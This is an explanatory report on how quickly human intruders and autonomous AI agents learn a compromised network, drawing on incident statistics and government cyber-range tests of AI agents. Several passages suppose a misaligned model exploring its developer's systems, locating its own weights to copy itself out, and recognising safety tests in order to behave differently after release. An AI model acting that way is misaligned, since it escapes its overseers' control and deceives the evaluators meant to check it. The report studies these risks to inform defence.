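# How Fast an Autonomous AI Agent Could Learn Its Surroundings After Gaining a Foothold

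## What a foothold is and what the intruder still has to learn

In computer security, a foothold is the first machine, account or container (a walled-off portion of a machine in which a program runs) that an intruder controls in a network. It may be a receptionist's laptop, a forgotten web server or one employee's login. The intruder still has to find out what else is on the network, where the organisation keeps the things worth stealing, and whether anyone has noticed the intrusion. Human attackers have done this work for decades, and AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools over many steps without a person approving each one, now do it too. Their speed matters to the companies that build them because, if a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) started exploring its developer's own systems, staff would have only until it finished exploring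 to stop it.

An intruder learns very little from the foothold itself. Which machine it is depends mostly on luck, such as which employee out of hundreds opened the wrong message or which server happened to face the internet. An ordinary work machine holds what its user needs for the job, which rarely includes a map of the network. Some footholds also stop working once a password changes, as MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, notes in the definition of initial access in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of what intruders do. In ATT&CK's section on phones, MITRE adds that intruders on a new system must work out what they now control and what use it is to them.

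*Reframing Threat Detection* (2019) includes a first-person account of this by an experienced operator, someone who carries out intrusions. The operator assumes that entry will eventually succeed and complains that defenders who focus on it overlook most of an intrusion's time and effort. Once an intruder is inside, the operator says, "the first thing to consider is internal network reconnaissance". This is one person's account, with no estimate of the hours involved, but it fits MITRE's description.

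### The order of an intrusion

An intrusion has four broad phases. The intruder gains access, learns about the surroundings (discovery), moves from the first machine to others (lateral movement) and then does whatever the intrusion was for, such as copying files out or encrypting them for ransom.

ATT&CK divides an intrusion more finely. Its current version, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics for attacks on organisations' networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE uses "tactic" to mean the reason for an action. Reconnaissance and resource development come before entry. Collection, exfiltration (moving data out of the network) and impact (damage) make up the objective. Most of the others are supporting tasks that can go on throughout, such as maintaining the foothold, gaining higher permissions, stealing credentials (passwords, keys and similar secrets) and hiding.

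MITRE defines discovery as the techniques an intruder uses to learn about the system and internal network and "orient themselves before deciding how to act". The definition also includes exploring what is around the entry point and how it could serve the intruder's current objective. MITRE defines reconnaissance as gathering information to plan future operations, such as details of the victim's staff, organisation and infrastructure. Some of this information can help an intruder decide in advance which objectives to prioritise after entry. An intruder may therefore arrive knowing a fair amount about a company but almost nothing about its network.

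Many writers use "reconnaissance" for work done both before and after the foothold, though ATT&CK calls the later kind discovery. *About being the Tortoise or the Hare?* (2018) describes the attack life cycle that the security firm Mandiant uses in its annual M-Trends reports. The cycle begins with initial reconnaissance and has "internal reconnaissance" after the foothold. *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques* (2021) also divides reconnaissance into external and internal. Studying a company's public website and working out its file servers are different jobs, so it is worth checking which side of the foothold a figure for how fast attackers "do reconnaissance" refers to.

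The phases also repeat. MITRE explains in its description of lateral movement that intruders often have to explore the network to find their target and then move through several systems and accounts to reach it. Every new machine has its own neighbours, so every move starts another round of discovery. The operator in *Reframing Threat Detection* describes the whole campaign as a cycle of taking out some information, evaluating it, and perhaps changing the mission as a result.

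### Four questions

Environmental awareness is an intruder's knowledge of the place they have broken into. It covers where they are, what they can reach, where the valuable things are, and what is watching them.

The idea of grading such knowledge comes from a different field. Mica Endsley, later Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, set out a theory of situational awareness in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* summarises the theory's three levels as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. Research on the subject grew mainly out of aviation accidents. A pilot may read the altimeter correctly (perception) but fail to grasp that the aircraft is descending towards high ground (comprehension), and so not foresee the collision (projection).

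The four questions cover what an intruder has to know, and Endsley's levels describe how well it has to know it. The levels fit an intruder imperfectly, because a pilot has instruments that engineers designed to show the state of the aircraft, while an intruder has no equivalent and faces people who would rather it stayed misinformed.

Take an invented firm of surveyors with forty staff, and an intruder who has just gained control of the receptionist's laptop.

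The intruder has to work out where it is. Perception is seeing the laptop's name and a calendar full of appointments. Comprehension is working out that the laptop is at the front desk of a surveying firm, and that its user may book meeting rooms but has no authority over anyone else's machine. Projection is realising that the intruder will lose its foothold when the receptionist shuts the laptop at half past five.

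The intruder has to learn what it can reach from the front-desk laptop. The laptop can connect to a printer, the mail service and a shared drive, but not to the accounts server, because only the finance staff's machines are allowed to. When part of the network doesn't answer, the intruder has no easy way to tell whether that part exists.

*Where are the valuable things?* The shared drive holds eleven years of folders, several named "Misc". One contains a confidential survey of a site that a developer is about to bid on. The staff know which one, but an intruder may have had the complete list of folders since the first minute without knowing which one matters. Nearly all the work of answering this question is therefore comprehension. The answer also depends on the intruder's purpose. The backups matter more if the goal is to extort money from the firm.

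The intruder has to learn what is watching it. It can see the security program running on the laptop, but it can't as easily see the outside company that receives the program's alerts, or the office manager who reads a summary of unusual logins every Monday. One of the "Misc" folders could be a decoy that raises an alarm when anybody opens it.

Some of these answers are lists, which an AI agent can read quickly. Others only become available on the office's weekly schedule. An agent that gains access on a Thursday still has to wait for the Monday summary, which limits how much time it can save.

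### The other meaning of situational awareness

In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually refers to what a model knows about itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls a model situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in testing or deployment. The paper's fuller definition has three conditions: the model knows, in technical detail, how developers train, test and release models like it; it can recognise which of those stages it is in; and it holds all this as knowledge about itself, which philosophers call self-locating knowledge. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads that the actor Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He now knows this but won't act on it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

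"Model situational awareness" is a convenient name for this sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats it as a spectrum that researchers can test through behaviour, and warns against confusing it with awareness in philosophy or psychology. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides the spectrum into five levels. From lowest to highest, a model can identify itself as an AI, tell evaluation from deployment, understand its own training, reason about what its outputs will mean for its future existence or modification, and predict its own behaviour. The paper treats the top two levels as the critical safety concern. None of the five covers knowledge of surrounding systems such as file servers, so a model could score well on all of them without knowing what machine it was running on.

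The two senses do overlap in research on testing. *AI Awareness* (2025) contrasts Endsley's three steps with what researchers examine in language models: whether a model can tell training, evaluation and deployment apart, whether it notices important features of its surroundings, especially threats, and whether it adapts its behaviour accordingly. Noticing threats is close to asking "what is watching me?" *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) also uses the term "situational awareness" for two sets of tests, one based on perception, comprehension and projection, and another that includes questions about the model's own identity.

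Environmental awareness and self-locating knowledge both matter for a model inside a laboratory. Such a model doesn't need to break in, because the laboratory has already given it an account or a container to work in, often within a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems). It therefore starts with something close to a foothold. If it set out to copy itself elsewhere, it might use environmental awareness to find a store holding the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of a dozen different models. It would then need self-locating knowledge to identify which of the dozen it was.

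The question "What is watching me?" also changes when the intruder is a model. A human intruder worries about security staff. A model also has to consider testers, and the entire network around it may be a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. Berglund and colleagues are concerned with a model that recognises a safety test, passes it, and behaves differently after release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) goes further and calls situational awareness plausibly a precondition for successful misaligned power-seeking, because a model may need a sophisticated understanding of its own position to make plans that would disempower humans. A model could also make the opposite mistake, mapping a real network accurately but taking it for a simulation.

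### Why nobody has timed "full" awareness

It makes more sense to ask how long an intruder takes to learn enough for a particular objective than how long it takes to learn the whole network, because there is no agreed point at which a network is fully known. An intruder who wants one person's mailbox can stop learning long before one who wants to disable every server and its backups. Networks also change while the intruder studies them, as staff replace laptops and passwords expire. The intruder has no complete record of the network to check findings against, and the defenders often lack one too.

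Public records don't show how long that takes either. VERIS, a public format for describing security incidents, does include a timeline. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) lists its five parts: the incident date, then the times to compromise, exfiltration, discovery and containment. "Discovery" in VERIS is the moment somebody discovers the incident, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning in ATT&CK. No field records what the intruder learned and when. The units are also coarse, running from "seconds" through "months" to "never" and "unknown".

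Watching intruders directly gives slightly better evidence of how quickly they learn a system. *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* (2021) recorded what people did after logging in to three honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders. A sizable number did nothing, and the researchers suggest that many of them may only have been curious whether a leaked password worked. One honeypot drew too few visits for proper statistics. Attacks on the control system lasted longest on average, which perplexed the researchers, though they thought the small number of cases might explain it. Even with many more visitors, the length of a visit would not show when the visitor understood the system.

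A log may show that a human attacker listed 300 files at 10:04, but it cannot show when the attacker realised which file mattered. AI agents are easier to study in this respect because whoever runs one can keep a timed transcript of every action it took and any reasoning it wrote down.

### The clocks that stand in for it

Security companies do publish intervals between events that leave traces. Three of these intervals come up often, and each is relevant to a different part of the problem.

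CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) defines breakout time as the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system. It shows that the intruder found at least one answer to "what can I reach?" But an intruder can take a second machine within seconds and still know nothing about the rest of the network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also describes espionage groups that gather intelligence from a compromised network device without needing to move deeper. Such a group may learn a great deal without ever moving to a second system, which leaves no breakout time to measure.

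Hand-off time runs from first access until one criminal group passes that access to another. The median had fallen to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), because the group that breaks in now installs the second group's preferred software during the initial infection. The second group then uses it when it chooses. The figure therefore measures an arrangement between criminals and has little to do with learning. At most, it relates slightly to "where am I?", because the first group may know whose network it has entered.

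Dwell time is the time from first access until somebody detects the intrusion. It is ambiguous evidence about the question "what is watching me?", because a long stay may mean that the intruder understood the monitoring or that there was none. Mandiant links some of the longest stays to equipment that ordinary security software does not cover. In ransomware cases, attackers often end the dwell time deliberately by telling the victim, as they did in 44% of those that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Dwell time is therefore an upper limit on how long an intruder could learn unnoticed, but it does not measure how much of that time the learning took.

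With invented times, the surveyors' office might look like this:

| When | What happens | Which clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | A criminal group gains control of the receptionist's laptop | None; all three start |
| Monday, 09:01 | It passes the access to a second group | Hand-off time: 1 minute |
| Monday, 09:35 | The second group takes over the machine that hosts the shared drive | Breakout time: 35 minutes |
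| Wednesday, 15:10 | It works out which folder holds the confidential survey | None |
| Friday, 18:00 | It copies the survey out | None |
| Monday, two weeks after entry, 09:00 | The office manager notices an unusual login | Dwell time: 14 days |

None of the three clocks records the moment on Wednesday afternoon when the intruders learn where the valuable things are. The VERIS field for time to exfiltration comes closest, because intruders who take the survey on Friday must have had access to it by then. It gives only a loose upper limit, since intruders who copy the whole drive can take the survey without ever learning that they have it.

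## How quickly human attackers learn a network, from incident records

Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly statistics on how fast intruders moved, and the newest mostly cover 2025. The statistics measure the time to different events, and an intruder must learn much more about the network to reach some of these events than others.

### The first move to another machine

CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average breakout time for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began extracting data within four minutes of entry. The average a year earlier was 48 minutes, according to FIR Risk Advisory's *48 Minutes to Breakout*, a digest of several companies' reports.

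*Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) draws on thousands of incidents that the security company ReliaQuest investigated in 2025 and reports a similar figure, an average breakout time of 34 minutes. The fastest breakout took four minutes, and the fastest data theft took six. Two companies separately arrived at roughly half an hour, which is some reason to believe the figure.

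Breakout time is still poor evidence of how quickly intruders learn a network. In 47% of ReliaQuest's incidents, the intruders had high privileges before they touched the network. CrowdStrike (2026) found no malware in 82% of its detections, because the intruders were using valid credentials and approved connections. To break out, an intruder who arrives with an administrator's password needs to know of one other machine and little else. The record breakout took 27 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to read a list of servers, let alone choose one, so it was probably automated or planned in advance.

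*Cat's Got Your Files* (2025), one of The DFIR Report's detailed case timelines, describes a March 2025 intrusion in which the intruder moved through the network much faster than it learned it. The intruder logged in with a working password and started exploring at once. Ten minutes later it was on a domain controller, a server that manages the accounts in a Windows network. The analysts think it had obtained the necessary administrator account before the break-in. The breakout took about a third of CrowdStrike's average time, but the intruder was still exploring on the ninth day.

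| Day | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scanned the network, reached the domain controller, looked for the servers that host virtual machines, browsed shared folders |
| 2 | Logged in to several of those servers but did nothing on them |
| 3–5 | No reported activity |
| 6 | Scanned the network again, browsed more folders, copied files out |
| 7 | No reported activity |
| 8 | Scanned again, reviewed accounts and security settings, looked at more servers and network equipment |
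| 9 | Scanned once more, then encrypted backup and file servers |

The intrusion lasted just under 178 hours. The intruder had administrator access to the network from the first day but did not carry out the theft until day six. It's unclear why the intruder kept scanning. It may have been checking for changes, or may not have kept good notes.

### Reaching the central directory

The statistic that comes closest to measuring discovery speed is in Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases that the British security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Sophos timed how long intruders took to target Active Directory, the central directory of users, groups and machines on a Windows network. The median was 3.40 hours. SecurityBrief UK noted that it was 11 hours in the previous year's report.

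The directory matters because an intruder who can read it has much of a map of the network, including the machines' names and which accounts have authority over them. Trying to access it suggests that the intruder has at least understood what kind of network this is. But Sophos counts attempts, so the 3.40-hour figure doesn't show how many intruders got in, and those who did still had to work out which machines and accounts mattered.

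Most of the victims were also small. In Sophos's data, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees and 56% had 250 or fewer. A small firm may keep its entire directory on one server, while a multinational can have many servers and several separate directories. A median drawn mainly from small firms is therefore weak evidence about how long intruders would need at a multinational.

Attackers probably spend some of the 3.40 hours waiting. The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* describes an intrusion in July 2025 that began when an administrator unknowingly installed the intruders' software. The intruders didn't start exploring until about five hours later. At another victim of the same campaign, 40 minutes passed before they installed the program they used to control the machine. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* mentions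 a third case, in which the group that took over began hands-on activity roughly 70 minutes after the infection. These gaps may depend on when one of the criminals is at a keyboard, which wouldn't delay an AI agent that was already running.

The median time for one group to hand off access to another has fallen to 22 seconds. In 2022 it was more than eight hours, according to Kutscher, which left time to advertise the access and find a buyer. Most intrusions involve no hand-off. Help Net Security reports that hand-offs occurred in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

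### The time until data leaves or the ransomware runs

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents that the company's response team, Unit 42, handled in 2025. The median time from first compromise to confirmed data theft was two days. The fastest quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes in 2024, and 22% took under an hour.

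These figures are better evidence of learning than breakout times, because an attacker has to find something before stealing it. Sophos reports a longer figure for the same interval, 78.83 hours, so defenders in its cases typically had about three days to act before the theft. Detection typically followed only 1.87 hours after the theft.

Huntress, another security company, reports in its *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) that the average time from first access to the launch of ransomware rose from 17 hours in 2024 to 20 hours in 2025. Huntress thinks intruders now put stealth ahead of speed and spend longer finding and copying data, often leaving the theft to the last six hours. It also found longer pauses between stages of an attack, which it attributes to slower hand-offs and to ransomware groups taking on more work.

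Mandiant's 22 seconds and the slower hand-offs in Huntress's data can both be right if the second group receives access almost at once and then leaves the victim in a queue. Mandiant's figure covers only the time until the group can get in, while Huntress's also includes the wait until the ransomware runs.

Single cases vary far more than the averages. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *A ransomware speed record* describes a case reported by the security company Barracuda in which attackers went from first compromise to full encryption in three hours. In the two timelines from The DFIR Report, the ransomware ran after about 44 and 178 hours. Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026) describes a group that needed 120 hours just to get from entry to full administrator rights. These intruders were all doing broadly the same job, but differences in network size, the passwords they started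 with, and their other work at the time probably explain some of the spread.

### What distorts the figures

The 72-minute figure has lost its context through repetition. In the full report, it is the limit for the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the median, given just below it, is two days, or 40 times longer. The blog post announcing the findings, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), omits the median and describes 72 minutes as what attackers needed "in the fastest cases we investigated", although more than a fifth of cases took under an hour. Palo Alto Networks' *The Briefing Behind the 2026 Global IR Report*, a promotional page, says that defenders once had days to respond and now have minutes. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* presents the figure as the time that attackers in general require.

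The fourfold speed-up since 2024 is also less dramatic than it sounds. In 2024, 19% of incidents reached data theft within an hour and 25% within 285 minutes. In 2025, 22% did so within an hour and 25% within 72 minutes. If all four percentages refer to the same kind of case, the share that reached data theft within 72 minutes was between 19% and 25% in 2024 and 25% in 2025, a rise of at most six percentage points. The time by which 25% of incidents had reached data theft fell so far because few intrusions in 2024 took between one and five hours to get there.

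Averages have a different weakness in that a few slow cases can pull them up. If nine breakouts take 10 minutes and one takes 200, the average is 29 minutes, nearly three times as long as nine of the ten intruders took.

The average breakout time excludes intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine, because they never break out. These missing cases may matter more, since slow intruders give defenders the most opportunity to stop them. Better defence could therefore lower the average without any attacker becoming faster.

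Interrupted intrusions are hard to interpret as evidence of how quickly attackers learn a network. Cisco Talos' *Stopping ransomware before it starts* examines incidents that looked like the build-up to ransomware but ended before widespread encryption. Talos acknowledges that it often struggles to determine what an intruder was after, and that some may have been brokers who meant only to sell the access. Without knowing the goal, analysts cannot tell how much more the intruder needed to learn.

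The mix of cases also changes the results. Sophos combines customers who call for help in an emergency, whose median dwell time was five days, with customers whose systems it already monitors, whose median was two. Monitored customers supplied 69% of the 2025 cases, and the overall median was three days. In the previous year's report, the overall median fell from four days to two because Sophos had started including monitored customers, according to SecurityBrief UK. Palo Alto Networks says its cases had escalated until the victim's security staff called for help, so they would not include intrusions that those staff noticed and stopped within hours.

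Investigators also see only part of what an intruder does. SANS, a security training organisation, cites CrowdStrike cases in which intruders spent three hours in a network and touched only one machine with monitoring software. They did the rest of their work from unmonitored systems, where any exploring would be hard to reconstruct. Logs can also be missing. Some of the firewalls that Sophos examined kept their records for seven days, and some for only 24 hours. Airbus Protect could not establish exactly how the intruders in its 120-hour case got in, because the victim's logging was poor. When the earliest traces are gone, investigators may date the start of an intrusion too late and underestimate how long it took.

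CrowdStrike and Sophos calculate increases in speed differently. CrowdStrike describes the fall from 48 to 29 minutes as a 65% increase in speed, though the time itself fell by 40%. Sophos describes the change from 11 hours to 3.40 hours as a 70% speed-up, which is roughly the percentage by which the time fell. By CrowdStrike's method, the Sophos figure would be an increase of more than 220%.

All of these companies sell protection against the attacks they count. ReliaQuest warns of four-minute breakouts and, on the same page, advertises an average containment time of four minutes, "fast enough to counter the most rapid breakouts". This is a reason to distrust the choice of headline more than the data. Huntress and Sophos have just as much to gain from alarming their customers, yet Huntress reported that ransomware had slowed down and Sophos played down the role of AI.

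The companies disagree about AI's role, which affects whether their figures still describe human speed. CrowdStrike attributes the faster breakouts to AI, but its main supporting statistic, an 89% rise in activity by groups that use AI, measures the number of attacks rather than their speed. Palo Alto Networks also credits AI but acknowledges that attackers do much of their AI work on their own systems, where investigators can't see it. Sophos found only one proven use of generative AI by an attacker in its year's caseload, a faked video message that the recipient reported before it led to anything. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. On this evidence, the 2025 figures mostly describe people using ordinary automated tools, some of them with an AI model's help.

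### Why criminals and spies differ so much

Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Mandiant reports an average of 393 days for cases involving one stealthy program that spies install on network equipment.

These differences follow from what each kind of intruder wants. A ransomware group gets paid only after it announces itself, and each extra day inside the network is another chance for someone to notice it first. Spies can keep collecting new information, such as incoming email, for as long as they have access, but being noticed ends the operation. Kutscher describes the two groups as diverging in 2025, with criminals aiming for immediate damage and spies for extreme persistence.

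A spy may therefore know a network well by the second week and stay for another four months. Mandiant found the same 122-day median for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities. Their employers give them accounts and presumably show them around, so their dwell time is roughly how long they keep the job.

The overall median time before an intrusion was discovered rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, so it could have happened without any attackers changing pace. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. The time also depends heavily on who discovers the intrusion. Help Net Security reports that organisations that discovered it themselves did so in about nine days, while those told by an outsider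 had a median of 25.

Criminals wait as well, though usually only for hours. Sophos found that they launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's working hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday. Because 118 of the week's 168 hours fall outside that period, attacks launched at random times would produce a figure of about 70%. The higher share suggests that some groups are ready earlier and wait until staff have gone home. For data theft the share is 79%, which is closer to chance.

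Almost nothing is known about how quickly spies learn a network. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, so investigators who arrive after 393 days find no records from the first weeks, when the intruder presumably did most of the learning.

### How long discovery alone takes

None of these companies publishes a separate time for discovery, but the case timelines give some idea of how long parts of it take. Listing machines is quick. The DFIR Report records that on day six of the 178-hour intrusion, one scan contacted multiple machines over roughly two minutes. The intruder then created a text file, probably to read through the results. Human attackers already use software to list machines quickly, so an AI agent could save little time there. It could save more in reading the results and deciding what to do next.

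Incident records give only upper limits on how long those later steps took. In Sophos's cases, half of the intruders who went after the central directory had learned enough to try within 3.40 hours. In the thefts that Palo Alto Networks timed, the intruders had found something to take within 72 minutes in a quarter of cases and within two days in half. Huntress's averages suggest a limit of roughly 14 hours for ransomware groups, assuming they typically start copying data about six hours before the end of a 20-hour intrusion.

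All of these limits include time when nobody was exploring. The intruder in the 178-hour case was active on only five of the nine days, and the published timeline doesn't give the total hours at the keyboard. Criminals probably need hours of actual work, spread over anything from an hour to a week, to learn enough about a network to steal something or demand a ransom. For spies, the only available limits are the dwell times, which run to months.

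Neither group has a lower limit, since an intruder may open the right folder ten minutes after entry and then wait until Friday night to copy it.

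## How AI agents perform in simulated networks

A cyber range removes most of the waiting that makes incident records hard to interpret. Every attempt starts from the same place, and researchers can log each action. Several groups have tested AI agents in these ranges. Their results are good evidence of how far an agent gets without help, but only a few measure how long it takes.

### The Last Ones

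The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built "The Last Ones," a simulated company network for AI agents to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines. The agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps that leads to data in a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores the agent by how far along the chain it gets. The Decoder lists the first milestone as initial reconnaissance and the ninth as full network takeover.

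"Reconnaissance" here means what ATT&CK calls discovery, because the agent starts inside the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its ranges as networks "where initial access has already been gained". Later steps must also involve discovery, since the agent has to find its way through the other subnets, but the score does not count discovery separately.

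AISI has published two estimates of how long a human expert would need. Its paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimates 14 hours. An AISI blog post from April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, estimates 20 hours and doesn't explain the change. An agent that finished in ten hours would therefore be 1.4 times as fast as the expert by the earlier estimate and twice as fast by the later one.

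The steps also vary a lot in length. In the paper, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equates to roughly 6 of the expert's 14 hours. The other ten would take the expert about eight hours, an average of 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for each of the first 22. The early steps, where discovery begins, are mostly quick, so a run can complete two thirds of the steps while covering less than half of the expert's time.

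AISI limits each run by tokens, the units of text a model processes, not by time. The usual budgets are 10 million and 100 million tokens. Runs this long produce far more text than a model can process at once, so the software around the model condenses earlier parts of the record as the run continues. The agent may therefore lose some details of what it found in the first hour.

### From two steps to thirty-two

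In AISI's tests, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps and one from April 2026 completed an average of 22, though the later model had ten times the budget. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 are OpenAI models, and the others in the table are from Anthropic.

| Model | Average steps, 10 million tokens | Average steps, 100 million tokens | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | Not tested | None |
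| Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview | – | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the figure of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, and AISI's post later that May gives 3 in 10. With so few attempts, the difference means little. On The Last Ones alone, even the newer Mythos Preview's lead over the older version could be luck. But the newer version also finished AISI's other range, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

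Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model. AISI found that progress rises log-linearly with tokens, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of steps, about six for Opus 4.6. If the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to average 22 steps. The newer Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million, an improvement about equal to that from a tenfold increase in tokens.

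Small error rates add up over a long chain of steps. If every step had the same chance of success and failures were independent, which is only roughly true, an agent would need to succeed at 96% of steps to finish the chain 3 times in 10, and at 98% to finish it 6 times in 10. A jump in completed attacks can therefore come from a small gain in reliability, even without any gain in speed.

Models differ much less on the early steps than on the later ones. In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. On average, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in the comparison. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. An agent that can't complete the attack may still learn its immediate surroundings as efficiently as one that can.

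### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a harder range on 1 December 2026, and this time reported elapsed times. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route for an intruder to find. The agents started on a machine that had a network connection but no account. AISI told them only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's systems.

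Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, 64% less than GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 per run, less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra.

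The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the model's median time on the same network. Much of the difference may come from which idea the agent happened to try first. A defender who planned around the median would respond to the fastest run ten hours too late.

These times are upper limits, probably loose ones, on how long the agents needed to learn enough for one objective. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Some of that is learning about the surroundings, but much of it is devising a way through a defence the agent has already found. The published times don't separate the two.

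The conditions also favoured the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a mistake in the range's configuration gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results.

### What agents miss

Although a complete attack shows that an agent learned enough to succeed, a failed one is often more informative about discovery. Two research groups in China have published tests with many failures.

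*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Only 43 of the machines lie on a route that leads further into a network. The other 113 make the simulation more realistic, since most machines in a real network are no use to an intruder. The agent gets the address of an entry point and has to take control of as much as it can within two hours and 500 actions.

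The best of the six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks on average. Its runs averaged 85 minutes, and the other systems' averages ranged from 81 to 111 minutes. The agents stopped when they had finished, given up or run out of budget, so these times don't show how long anything took to learn.

The agents used the largest shares of their actions to look for reachable services and try to break into them. Much of that effort went into machines with no weaknesses. Liu and colleagues say an experienced human tester would first rank the machines by what each one exposes and what it might lead to, and that the agents often couldn't do this.

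In one representative failure, the agents took over the company's internal wiki but didn't search it systematically, although it held the information that led to the next system. A new employee looking for that information would probably have started by reading the wiki. In terms of Endsley's levels, the agents perceived the wiki but didn't comprehend what it was for.

Results varied widely between identical runs. The same agent could take over a machine on one attempt and fail on the next. GPT-5.5's score rises from 31.7% to 43.9% if any success in three attempts counts. In some ranges, even the best agents got no further than the entry point. Some ranges also contained honeypots, which the agents repeatedly set off, leaving warnings in the logs. The agents often recovered quickly when security software removed something they had installed, but they paid little attention to how they were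 being monitored.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used AI agents to assemble the ranges in *RangeFactory*. The agents linked known vulnerabilities into chains of three, one in each layer of a company-like network, and kept only the ranges that an AI agent, given instructions, had successfully attacked from end to end. The resulting 1,148 ranges were therefore all within an AI agent's abilities, at least with help, but real networks may not be.

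Jiang and colleagues then gave four models one attempt of up to an hour at each range. They varied how much the agent knew at the start, so this is the most direct test of how much discovery matters. Kimi-K3, the strongest of the four, completed the chain in 15.4% of attempts when it had only an entry address and an objective. With a map of the network, it succeeded in 20.1%. When it also knew which services to target, their known weaknesses and the credentials it would need, it succeeded in 55.7%.

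The map added two to five percentage points for the four models. Either the agents were already mapping the network easily on their own, or they couldn't make much use of a map. The unread wiki suggests the second explanation, though both could be true. The much larger gain from the full information is harder to interpret, because that information includes more than an agent would normally discover. Jiang and colleagues add that the models may already have known about the weaknesses from training.

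Even with full information, many agents gained a foothold but then got stuck. Kimi-K3 reached the first objective in 73.8% of attempts, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%, so each further move succeeded about 87% of the time. Among the weaker models, up to 47% of the runs that gained a foothold never completed the chain.

### How long the early steps take

RangeFactory also includes four versions of every chain, which differ only in how many other machines surround it. The extra machines slowed the agents down, even though the agents had full information in this comparison and so already knew which services to target.

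| Visible machines (approximate) | Kimi-K3: success | Kimi-K3: median minutes | GPT-5.6-Luna: success | GPT-5.6-Luna: median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.8% | 33.2 | 29.0% | 19.0 |
| 12 | 57.3% | 40.1 | 25.8% | 23.0 |
| 31 | 53.9% | 48.4 | 22.5% | 29.0 |
| 50 | 50.2% | 56.7 | 19.2% | 35.0 |

Between the smallest and largest networks, each extra machine added about 22 seconds to GPT-5.6-Luna's runs, about 33 to Kimi-K3's, and 39 to those of the slowest of the four models. The true increases may be larger, because many runs in the largest networks ended near the one-hour limit. GPT-5.6-Luna's times were shorter partly because it gave up earlier than the others and explored less on the difficult attacks, so they aren't evidence of greater skill.

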